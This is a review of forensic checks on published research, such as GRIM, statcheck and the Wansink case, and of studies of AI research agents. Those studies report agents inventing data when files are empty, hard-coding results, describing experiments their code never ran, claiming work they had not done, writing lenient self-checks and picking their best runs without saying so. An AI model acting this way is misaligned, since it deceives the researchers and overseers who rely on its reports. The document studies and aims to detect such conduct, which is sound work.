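GRIM needs more human judgement than statcheck because someone has to decide whether it applies. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* takes several examples from PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers. In one, a small study of a psychotherapy for depression reported a mean of 56.47 for ten patients on a symptom checklist, which fails GRIM. Checklist totals are usually whole numbers, so this is a fair use of the test. The same study also used a quality-of-life index, whose scores may be weighted or averaged, so a failure there would mean nothing. The preprint advises critics to state their assumptions with the result, by writing that a mean is inconsistent *if* the scores were whole numbers and the sample size is right.

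Pleunes built language-model versions of both tools, in which the model extracts the numbers and ordinary code does the arithmetic. The statcheck version used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 40 articles from the same hand-checked set. It found 805 of 869 listed results, or 93%. Most of the 64 it missed should not have been on the list, usually because the article gave no p-value. Without those entries, the rate rises to 98%. Of its 64 flags, 53 were correct, or 60 under the stricter definition. Processing an article three times cost about two cents.

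The comparison with the original program is not quite fair, because Pleunes left out eight articles whose tables were missing from the web versions. Even if the model had extracted nothing from those eight, it would still have extracted 72% of the full set, compared with statcheck's 61%.

The GRIM version did badly, although it used the larger GPT-4o. It flagged 117 means in 40 articles, but Brown and Heathers had marked only 20 of those means as inconsistent. Thirteen of the flags came from ten articles that contained nothing GRIM could test. It also missed 41 of the 61 means Brown and Heathers had marked, 22 of them because they were in tables. The model often wrongly assumed that a measurement had to be a whole number, or paired a mean with the wrong sample size. Brown warned Pleunes that the marks were incomplete and probably included a few mistakes, so the script's true precision is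 uncertain.

Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Newer models may well connect a mean on page nine with a sample size on page three, but Pleunes's figures don't measure how often they would. No reader, human or AI, can tell how a score was built if the paper leaves that out.

*Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* describes a three-day hackathon where researchers hoped to use statcheck and GRIM to screen the studies that go into meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier research. They tried this on one meta-analysis of eight studies about whether tired self-control leads to unethical behaviour. Removing the four flagged studies raised the pooled effect from 0.22 to 0.55, because three of the four had found an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers had removed studies for any inconsistency, however minor, so there is little reason to trust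 the larger figure more. They dropped their plan for a bigger screening project because too much of the work still had to be done by hand.

More thorough screening can also change conclusions. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites an assessment of 374 trials in 18 reviews of pregnancy research. The assessors judged that 95 of the trials should be excluded as untrustworthy, and excluding them changed 14 of the reviews.

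### Public flags and checks before publication

In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a co-author of the original statcheck survey, began a separate project, posting automated statcheck reports on 50,000 psychology articles to PubPeer. The German Psychological Society objected in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) that authors were not notified or given a chance to respond before the reports appeared. It also complained that a report was hard to remove even after a flag proved false, by which time the author's reputation had suffered. The society wanted people to stop using statcheck in articles and public posts until the tool's error rates were known.

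Five days later, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) published a *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*. They pointed out that they had already compared the program with manual checks, that authors could comment on PubPeer like anybody else, and that no diagnostic tool is perfect. They also defended public posting by noting that their earlier private letters about errors had led to no documented corrections. That is a good argument against relying on private letters, but it does not answer the complaint about notice, because Hartgerink could have sent each author the report a few weeks before posting it.

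Checking papers before publication avoids most of this dispute, because authors can fix real errors and explain false alarms in private. The publisher PsychOpen has run statcheck on every accepted research article since the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies. *Psychological Science* also piloted statcheck on submissions, as Nuijten discussed on the podcast Everything Hertz.

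Nuijten and Wicherts (2023) tested whether such checks work, using more than 7,000 articles. They compared two journals that had adopted statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. Inconsistencies fell more steeply in the journals that adopted statcheck than in the others.

The comparison journals help rule out a general improvement across psychology. But the journals using statcheck were not chosen at random. Editors who adopt it probably care more than most about accurate reporting, and may introduce other reforms around the same time. Nuijten and Wicherts also used statcheck to measure the outcome, so their study shows that authors published fewer of the errors statcheck can detect. If an author mistypes a t-value and then recalculates the p-value from it, the result will pass statcheck but still be wrong.

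### From a flag to a correction

Forensic checks have helped expose fraud on a large scale. In 2012 Carlisle reported that the baseline tables in one researcher's trials were highly unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. According to Klang and Olsson, the investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers.

But a wildly improbable table can have an innocent explanation. For PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, Carlisle's test gave a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated, and the authors retracted the paper and published a revised version. Staff at some sites had assigned whole households or clinics to one diet instead of randomising each person. Carlisle describes PREDIMED as the only one of the earlier detections that did not involve deceit. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues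 that only an investigation can establish the cause of an extreme p-value.

Investigations depend on institutions, which are often slow. *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty persuading universities and other employers to look into suspicious trials. More than a year after requesting one investigation, it had published a warning about the paper but was still waiting for the institution to finish. Rejecting a bad trial also did not always prevent its publication. Carlisle found that 24 of the submissions with false data were later published, 21 of them in other journals.

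The case of Brian Wansink shows how long the process can take even when the critics' evidence is public. Wansink, who ran the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, was well known for research on eating habits. In November 2016 he wrote a blog post praising a visiting student who had kept analysing data from a failed study at an all-you-can-eat pizza buffet until it yielded several papers. Many readers saw this as a description of selective reporting.

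Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown checked four of the buffet papers. In January 2017 they posted *Statistical heartburn*, which listed about 150 inconsistencies they had found in the printed statistics. The number of diners in each group changed within papers and from one paper to another. Some tests had more degrees of freedom than there were diners, which is impossible. Many t and F values did not follow from the means and SDs printed with them.

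The lab at first declined to share its data. In April 2017 Cornell said an internal review had not found scientific misconduct. Critics then found problems in Wansink's other papers, and in February 2018 BuzzFeed News published emails showing Wansink encouraging colleagues to search datasets for publishable results. That September, *JAMA* and two related journals retracted six papers on one day, because Cornell could not vouch for the results without the original data. The next day the university announced that a further investigation had found misconduct, including misreported data and a failure to preserve research records. Wansink resigned, admitting mistakes but denying fraud.

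Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown took about two months from the blog post to show that the four papers were unreliable. Cornell's finding came 20 months later and concerned how the lab had handled its data and records, which nobody could have established from the printed numbers.

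## What goes wrong when AI agents report their own experiments?

AI agents often describe experiments that their code does not perform, and some make up data when a file is missing. Researchers know this because the agents usually leave their code and logs behind. The best recent systems make far fewer such errors than the early ones. However, in a 2026 test, nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers, and six of the agents failed the integrity check on every paper.

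### Comparing papers with their code

The most detailed figures come from *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which is both a checking tool and a survey made with it. The tool hands a paper and its code to a coding agent, an AI system that can read files and run programs. The agent first lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, along with the figure labels. It then reads the code and any saved logs, which is enough to settle some of these claims. For the rest, it runs the experiments. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

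| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, or a run of it, supports the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data the paper describes |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from what the code produced |
| No code files | The agent cannot find the relevant code |
| Insufficient evidence | The agent finds some code but cannot reach a conclusion |

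If a claim has several faults, the agent records the one that comes earliest in the experiment, so wrong data takes priority over a wrong procedure.

"Fabrication" here does not imply intent. If a bug makes the code calculate a score differently from how the paper describes it, every number that depends on that score counts as experiment fabrication, just as it would if the agent had typed the numbers in by hand.

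Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied the tool to 144 papers containing 6,978 claims. It verified 50.0% of the claims, classified 21.2% as fabricated and could not settle the other 28.8%. The papers came from three fully automated systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS) and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, to which people could also contribute.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Not settled | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
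|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The fabrication rate ranges from 0.4% to 53.6%. According to the study's text, MLR-Agent is the worst source, but the rejected conference papers are slightly worse in the study's breakdown.

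The 11.7% for accepted papers is less reassuring than it looks, because the tool could settle fewer than a third of their claims. Of the claims it settled, 37% were fabricated, compared with 14% for AI Scientist.

Fabricated claims also tend to occur in the same papers. About half of MLR-Agent's claims were fabricated, but half of its papers contained no fabricated claims, which suggests that nearly all the claims in the other half were fabricated. One invented dataset invalidates every number calculated from it. The rate per claim therefore measures how much of the output is unreliable, not how many separate times an agent went wrong.

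### How reliable are FabScore's verdicts?

Six AI researchers reviewed the tool's fabrication flags on 30 of the papers, with two reviewers judging each flag and then agreeing on an answer. They confirmed 142 of 144 flags, a precision of 98.6%, and agreed with the tool about the type of fabrication in 119 of the 142. This is a strong result, although the reviewers could see the tool's verdict and explanation while judging, which may have made them more likely to agree.

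The tool's recall is unmeasured, because searching the papers for fabrications it had missed would have taken too much work. However, Chen, Zhao and colleagues did compare two coding agents on the same 30 papers, and chose Claude Code for the survey because it raised so few false alarms. OpenAI's Codex raised 337 flags, of which the reviewers confirmed 270. Its precision was lower, at 80.1%, but it found nearly twice as many confirmed fabrications. Unless Codex merely split the same results into more claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications and its recall was at most 53%. The overall rate of 21.2% is therefore more likely too low than too high.

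Language-model reviewers did much worse. Agents4Science had used them to review its submissions, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared those reviews with the tool's verdicts on 38 papers. The reviews raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims (13.8%). The rate was highest for data fabrication (51.9%) and lowest for experiment fabrication (10.2%), which was by far the most common type. Of the 49 reviews that caught anything, 63.3% relied on a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1% on a mismatch between the code and the text.

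### Ideas too complex to implement

Experiment fabrication accounts for 1,174 of the 1,479 fabricated claims. In 44.6% of those cases, the code contained a simulation or fixed values in place of part of the experiment. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% and defined success as reaching a goal within a set number of steps. Its evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of counting successes.

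Another 24.0% of the cases came from formulas that gave wrong values, and 18.8% from steps that ran in a different order or followed a different logic. Some of these are probably ordinary programming mistakes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues think the common cause is that the agents proposed ideas they could not implement and then took shortcuts. They infer this from the pattern of faults, which a language model sorted into categories, but a comparison of the systems gives it some support. AI Scientist, which starts from working code and fixed datasets, had a fabrication rate of 13.9%, with no data fabrication. MLR-Agent, which starts without a code template, had a rate of 50.9%. The two systems also used different models and tackled different tasks, so the template may not explain the whole gap.

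Both systems are old by this field's standards. AI Scientist wrote its papers with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MLR-Agent used o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later papers often cite *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MLR-Agent, for its finding that about 80% of coding agents' experimental results were fabricated or invalid. That figure describes the same generation of models.

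FARS is much newer. In February 2026 it wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, at an average cost of $1,040 each. Chen, Zhao and colleagues examined 30 of them and found only about five fabricated claims, in three papers. They suggest that FARS does better because it uses more advanced models and divides the work among several agents. However, they list its models as unknown, so the claim that the models are more advanced is a guess.

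Other evidence suggests that programming is no longer the main obstacle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the trial with two unpublished AI papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. Their recurring failures included misjudging what was worth publishing, being unable to back out of dead ends, and gradually departing from their instructions.

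### Missing data replaced with mock data

Only 99 of the claims in the FabScore survey involved data fabrication. In 64.6% of these, the code used mock data in place of the real data the paper described. One paper claimed a 15–30% improvement over earlier methods on real datasets, but its code contained a hard-coded list of scores, with the new method at the top, instead of any such comparison. A comment in the code correctly described the data as synthetic and for demonstration, but the paper did not disclose this.

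*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests how agents respond to 33 tasks that cannot be completed honestly. In one, the agent has to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines, but the data file contains only column headings. The agent can pass by stopping and explaining the problem. Yang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

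Human graders checked each of the 231 runs against a checklist written in advance and found explicit misconduct in 36 (15.6%). Including runs with unsound or incomplete work, 34.2% had problems. The tasks contained traps, such as empty data files, so these rates do not show how often agents misbehave in everyday research.

Three of the tasks supplied an empty source file, and all seven models invented data in all three. They differed in whether they disclosed this, and the graders classed seven of the 21 runs as misconduct. In the sensor task, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave figures for vibration and bearing temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file. When a model discloses that its data is simulated, its report does not mislead the reader, but it is still useless as evidence about the machines.

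Pressure to finish affected whether agents disclosed their fabrication. When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pushed agents to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents still invented data just as often, but they usually said so. A laboratory can easily make this change, though it leaves the underlying habit in place. Yang and colleagues attribute the habit to training that never taught models to refuse honestly, but their experiment varied only the prompt, so it cannot confirm that.

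Some models detected a problem and carried on anyway. Kimi 2.5 Pro detected that flame speed in one dataset jumped from about 19.5 to 32.5 cm/s, where physics predicts a steady fall. It separated out the data that didn't fit, fitted a curve to the rest, and presented the jump as evidence of two kinds of combustion, without considering a measurement error. Misconduct was most common with Kimi, occurring in 12 of its 33 runs, and least common with Claude, occurring in one.

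### Write-ups that drift from the record

An agent can also run a real experiment and then describe it wrongly. In the FabScore survey, 85.9% of result fabrications contradicted a log or results file that the agent had saved. Even a paper by FARS reported a difference of about 10 percentage points when its results file showed 2.2.

Newer agents still have this problem. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents, all considered leading systems as of August 2026, each attempted 15 of these projects. The agents received the original paper, code and data, and a full list of the conditions their work had to meet, including that every number in their own paper must trace to a log. They had no time limit and could review and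 improve their work in up to five further rounds.

A GPT-6-Astra judge inspected each of the 135 submissions four times. Only 21 passed the integrity check, which required a pass on every criterion. None of those 21 also met all of the scientists' other conditions.

| Agent | Submissions passing the integrity check, of 15 | Average share of integrity criteria passed | Submissions claiming work the agent had not done |
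|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 11 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

The check is strict because a submission must meet all of its roughly 18 integrity criteria. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 15% of the time. If submissions had to meet only 90% of the criteria, the top three agents would have 13, nine and nine passes. The other six would still have none, so strictness alone does not explain their results.

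The most common fault, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed work it had never completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as real, whereas simulated or fixed values were the leading cause of fabrication in the older papers. The two studies used different tools and definitions, so this contrast only suggests a shift from faking parts of experiments to misdescribing real ones.

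Many of the mismatches are small. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went back through the judge's explanations. In one case the paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs recorded 320, and in another it reported ten repeats of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. They also traced individual numbers and found that most of the unsupported ones were misattributed rather than invented.

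The agents' checks on their own work often failed to catch such errors. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the schedule instead of the plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete. The agent relied on this result in later reviews, so it never noticed the four missing experiments.

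Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no link between how long a submission took and whether it passed the integrity check, once they allowed for differences between agents and tasks. Submissions that passed did take less time, with a median of 2.3 hours against 9.2 for those that failed, but this was because the slower agents were worse at reporting their work.

The pass rates also depend on the judge, GPT-6-Astra, which was the same model as the top-scoring agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, twice as many as GPT-6-Astra had. Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first, the Anthropic agents second and the open-weight ones last, so the ranking is not just due to GPT-6-Astra favouring its own maker. Nobody has established which judge was more accurate. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to assess the scientific quality of some of the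 papers, but not whether the text matched the logs. The figure of 21 passes is therefore rough, but the large gap between the best and worst agents is better supported.

### Choosing the best run

Some agents also report selectively. In their summary of a test called InnovationEval, Owen and Bye (2026) conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI research, "but it will claim otherwise". The test, by the research organisation Epoch AI, required agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the human-designed method's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

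In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), as Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe it, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the rules did not allow.

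Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates a result more than picking the one run with the best average. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and chance typically shifts each score by one point. An agent runs the new method ten times and scores each run on three datasets. If it reports the run with the best average, it will show a gain of about 0.9 points. If it reports the best score on each dataset, the average gain will be about 1.5 points, and the three scores may come from three different runs.

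The other studies found little selective reporting. None of the seven models in SciIntegrity-Bench reported only favourable metrics on the tasks designed to tempt them to do so. The judge in Into the Unknown recorded failures on only 5% of the criteria for selective reporting. Agents may behave better on those tasks, or selective reporting may be harder to detect there because a judge has to look through the unreported runs to find it.

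## How much can be caught from an AI-written paper alone?

Most of the faults in the last section were found only because somebody checked the agents' code and logs. A reader with only the paper will catch far fewer. Arithmetic exposes some wrong scores, but very few of the fabricated results in the FabScore survey were mathematically impossible. Language models now find most numerical errors that make a paper contradict itself, but they have been poor at telling an invented experiment from a real one. Fake references are easier to find, because a checker can look them up.

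### Checking an evaluation score

The invented paper's 41.6% can't come from a single run of 150 prompts, but it could be an average over several runs. Three runs would give 450 answers, and 187 deceptive answers out of 450 is 41.6%. Two runs wouldn't work, because 124 and 125 out of 300 are 41.3% and 41.7%. A checker who finds the mismatch should look for a mention of repeated runs before suspecting anything worse.

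The agent might also have averaged the rates for separate categories. Suppose 80 of the prompts tempted the model to lie about its work and 70 tempted it to hide a mistake, and the model gave 30 deceptive answers to the first group and 32 to the second. Pooling the answers gives 62 out of 150, or 41.3%. Averaging the two categories' rates, 37.5% and 45.7%, gives 41.6%. Both figures are valid summaries of the same answers, and a reader can tell which one the agent used only if the paper explains the calculation.

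As with GRIM, a wrong score is harder to catch when it is based on more answers. For n answers, the probability that a random wrong percentage fails the check is about 1 − n/100 for whole percentages, 1 − n/1000 for one decimal place, and 1 − n/10,000 for two.

| Answers behind the score | Whole percentages | One decimal place | Two decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 150 | 0% | 85% | 98.5% |
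| 450 | 0% | 55% | 95.5% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

On a large test set, a score reported to one decimal place can never fail the check. Reporting a second decimal place restores most of the check's power and takes the author no extra work.

Many papers print a margin beside the score, which a reader can also check. The standard error of a percentage measures how far chance typically shifts it, and equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the percentage written as a decimal and n is the number of answers. For 42% of 150 answers, this is √(0.42 × 0.58/150), or about 4.0 percentage points. If a paper printed "42.0% ± 1.2" for those 150 answers, the 1.2 would need an explanation, because a standard error that small would require about 1,700 answers.

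The margin might instead describe how much the score varied between runs on the same prompts. Suppose the paper printed "41.6% ± 1.2" for three runs. The three counts must add up to 187. Counts of 61, 62 and 64 give a standard deviation of 1.0 points, and the next possible value is 1.4, so 1.2 can't be the standard deviation. It could be the standard error of the three-run average, which is the standard deviation divided by √3, if the counts were 59, 63 and 65. Even then, it would reflect only the randomness in the model's answers. A fresh set of prompts would typically shift the average by 2.3 to 4.0 points, depending on how consistently the model answers each prompt.

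### Checking several scores together

Alignment researchers also test monitors, which are programs that flag deceptive transcripts, and often report several scores for each. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) presents free software that tests whether such scores could all come from the same experiment. The user enters the scores, how they were rounded, and a description of the experiment, including the number of items of each kind.

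One of their examples applies equally well to a monitor tested on 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts. The reported scores are a sensitivity of 0.81, an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 0.4894. The sensitivity means the monitor caught 81 deceptive transcripts. The accuracy means it judged 931 of the 1,100 transcripts correctly, so it must have cleared 850 honest ones. Those counts give an F1 of 0.4894, so any other reported F1 would contradict them. An accuracy of 0.8474 would also make the set of scores impossible.

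When a test set is large, checking scores together can catch some errors that checking each score alone would miss. With 1,100 transcripts, any accuracy reported to three decimal places is possible, but an accuracy of 0.846 and a sensitivity of 0.810 allow only one F1 score, 0.489.

Such checks have found many problems in machine-learning papers written by people. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) reports errors or inconsistencies in 22 of 49 papers on predicting software defects. Kovács and Fazekas warn that the technique used in that study ignores rounding and averaging, so it may raise false alarms.

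In one case, arithmetic pointed to a flaw in an experiment's design. Several papers had reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical signals in the uterus, and other researchers had to rebuild the methods of 11 papers to find out why. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, re-examined one of these papers using only its printed scores. The paper used a public dataset of 38 premature births and 262 others, and averaged its scores over five parts of the data. None of the 918 ways of dividing the records into five could produce the printed averages.

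The averages are possible if the researchers added artificial cases, modelled on the 38 real ones, to make 244 before dividing the data. Near-copies of the test cases would then have ended up in the training data. The division that Fazekas and Kovács give as proof is very lopsided, with one premature birth in one part and 100 in another. This division shows that the explanation is possible, and the other researchers' rebuilding work makes it likely.

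Weighted averages are a common obstacle. Fazekas and Kovács found a highly cited paper on skin lesions whose scores looked impossible until they accounted for its unusual weighting by class size. An alignment paper may weight some categories of prompt more heavily, or use a grader that gives partial credit. A checker who doesn't know the weights can't work out which scores are possible.

Statcheck recalculates p-values, so it can't check a paper that reports no significance tests. A reader can still run a rough test by hand. If two models deceived the user on 42.0% and 34.0% of 150 prompts each, the difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 5.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. But if both models answered the same prompts, the right test compares them prompt by prompt, which requires the files with per-prompt results.

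### Few fabricated results are impossible

The FabScore survey suggests that arithmetic alone would catch few of the fabricated claims in AI-written papers. Chen and colleagues found 1,479 fabricated claims, including 206 result fabrications, where the printed number differed from what the code produced. Only 2.9% of those 206, or about six, were mathematically impossible, which is about one in 250 of all the fabricated claims.

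Six is a rough lower bound, because FabScore labels each claim only by its earliest fault. If an agent calculated an impossible percentage from mock data, the tool would record only data fabrication. The two earlier categories account for 1,273 of the 1,479 claims, and the survey doesn't show how many of those were also impossible. Among the remaining 206, an impossible number that also contradicted a log may appear only under the heading for logs.

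The true share is probably still small, because agents usually produce false numbers by running a program. A person who makes up a mean may pick digits that no sample could give, but a script that counts deceptive answers in 150 made-up rows will print a percentage that is possible for 150 rows, with the correct standard error. Some shortcuts are easier to catch. For example, the script that added random noise to a success rate of 0.85 did not use the number of trials, so it could have printed a rate that no whole number of successes would give.

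### Contradictions and omissions

Language models can search a paper for other kinds of mistake. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 check 2,500 published papers from three leading AI venues for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass removed likely false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers, so readers learn very little from knowing only that it flagged a paper.

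The researchers reviewed 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Most of the mistakes in the published papers were in the mathematics or the text, and only 9.3% were in tables and figures, where a safety assessor would look for results.

Newer models are better at finding numerical errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine-learning preprints from July 2026. Forty-five of them were numerical, such as a figure in the abstract that differed slightly from the one in the body, or percentages that added up to more than 100%. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 41 of the 45 (91.1%), as did Skepthical, the researchers' own tool, which runs code to check calculations. With only a one-sentence request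 for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.4%.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on the unaltered papers to count false alarms. A mix of language models and automatic checks classified 4.0% of Skepthical's flags as clearly false, compared with 13% (nine of 69) for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

Planted errors are probably easier to find than fabricated results. Changing one number in a sound paper makes that number inconsistent with the rest, but an agent that invents a result can repeat the same false number in the abstract, the table and the conclusion. This may partly explain why the language-model reviewers in the FabScore comparison missed most of the fabricated claims, although those reviewers were also older models.

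Missing information is harder still to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Selective reporting leaves the same kind of gap, because a reader who doesn't know about the unreported runs has no contradiction to find.

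### Recognising invented tables and papers

Another approach is to learn what fabricated results look like. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) collected 1,012 recent human-written natural language processing papers and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on similar topics, with invented results. Their program measures how well a language model predicts the digits in a table compared with its headings, and also checks the table's shape and simple patterns in the numbers. The fake tables tended to have repeated values, tidy sequences and fewer decimal places.

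Given one fake paper by GPT-4o and one human paper, the program would rate the fake as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. At a setting that wrongly flagged about 5% of human papers, it caught 93.3% of the fakes. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye scored 66% on the first measure.

Huang and colleagues then tried the program on 197 fakes by a newer model, GPT-5.2. The pairwise score fell to 88.3%, and at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the share of fakes the program caught fell from 93.3% to 21.8%. If 100 papers in a batch of 1,000 were fakes of this quality, the program would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 49 of the other 900.

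The program may have mainly learned how GPT-4o lays out tables. Table shape alone gave a pairwise score of 96.3% on GPT-4o's papers. The mismatch between digits and headings, which Huang and colleagues present as the key signal, gave 64% to 79%, depending on which language model measured it.

The choice of papers is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check research agents. An AI system wrote every fake in the study and people wrote every genuine paper, so the program may be detecting AI authorship instead of fabrication. A laboratory whose agents write all its papers needs to tell invented tables from real ones, but the study included no genuine AI-written papers. Huang and colleagues recommend the program only for deciding which papers a person should examine first.

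*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model reviewers would accept papers with no experiments behind them. GPT-5 wrote the papers, and three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. To decide what score counted as an acceptance, the researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that accepted about 32% of submissions. At the threshold chosen to match that rate, the reviewers accepted 32.0% to 67.0% of the fake papers, depending on how GPT-5 had written them. At a slightly lower threshold, they accepted 49.0% to 82.0%. The abstract published with the 2026 conference version gives the highest rate as 18%, which doesn't match these results.

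Asking the models directly about fabrication helped little. On a set of 50 real and 50 fake papers, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate model, o3, caught 82% of the fakes but also flagged 45% of the real papers. When asked only to look for fabrication, without writing a review, o3 flagged 98% of the fakes and 84% of the real papers. Current models may do better, but a fake paper that was consistent throughout would still give them little evidence of fabrication.

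### Looking up the references

A checker can test a paper's references against outside records without the author's help. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their program looked up each reference's identifier in the PubMed database and compared that record's title with the one in the paper. If the titles differed and filters for false alarms did not remove the reference, the program searched for it in PubMed and three other databases. The program counted the reference as fabricated if none of them contained it, and as an ordinary mistake if the work existed under a different identifier.

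The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with about one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one 2025 paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the program could check were fabricated. They fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

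The program's precision was 91%, but Practical Neurology notes that the audit did not estimate recall. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the audit also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Alignment papers mostly cite preprints and conference papers, which seldom have PubMed identifiers, so a checker for them would have to rely on other databases.

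Fake references are also appearing in AI research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined the papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

A reference that a program can't match is often real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, started with 464 candidate references and confirmed only 30 of them (about 6%) as fabricated after checking by hand. It counted only clear cases, so a few of the others may also have been fabricated.

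A fabricated reference is good evidence that nobody checked that part of the paper, and a reason to examine the rest more closely. Correct references are much weaker evidence that the results are sound, because an agent with a search tool can cite real papers to support an invented experiment. Even clear cases are seldom corrected. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the audit flagged remained uncorrected.

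## How can a number be traced to the run that produced it?

A reader with access to an agent's files can search them for a number in the paper, but a match proves little because a misattributed number would also be there. A better check compares the words around the number with the labels in the results files. An even more reliable method is to have the writing agent attach a short calculation to every number, and to rerun the calculation automatically after each edit. Even then, a number can pass if the agent has calculated the wrong quantity.

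### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers by hand in papers from the Into the Unknown benchmark. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction mistakes. The agents' files supported 158 of the remaining 211. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 did appear in the files, but they referred to something different there than in the paper. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the team put the share of unsupported numbers misattributed in this way at 81%.

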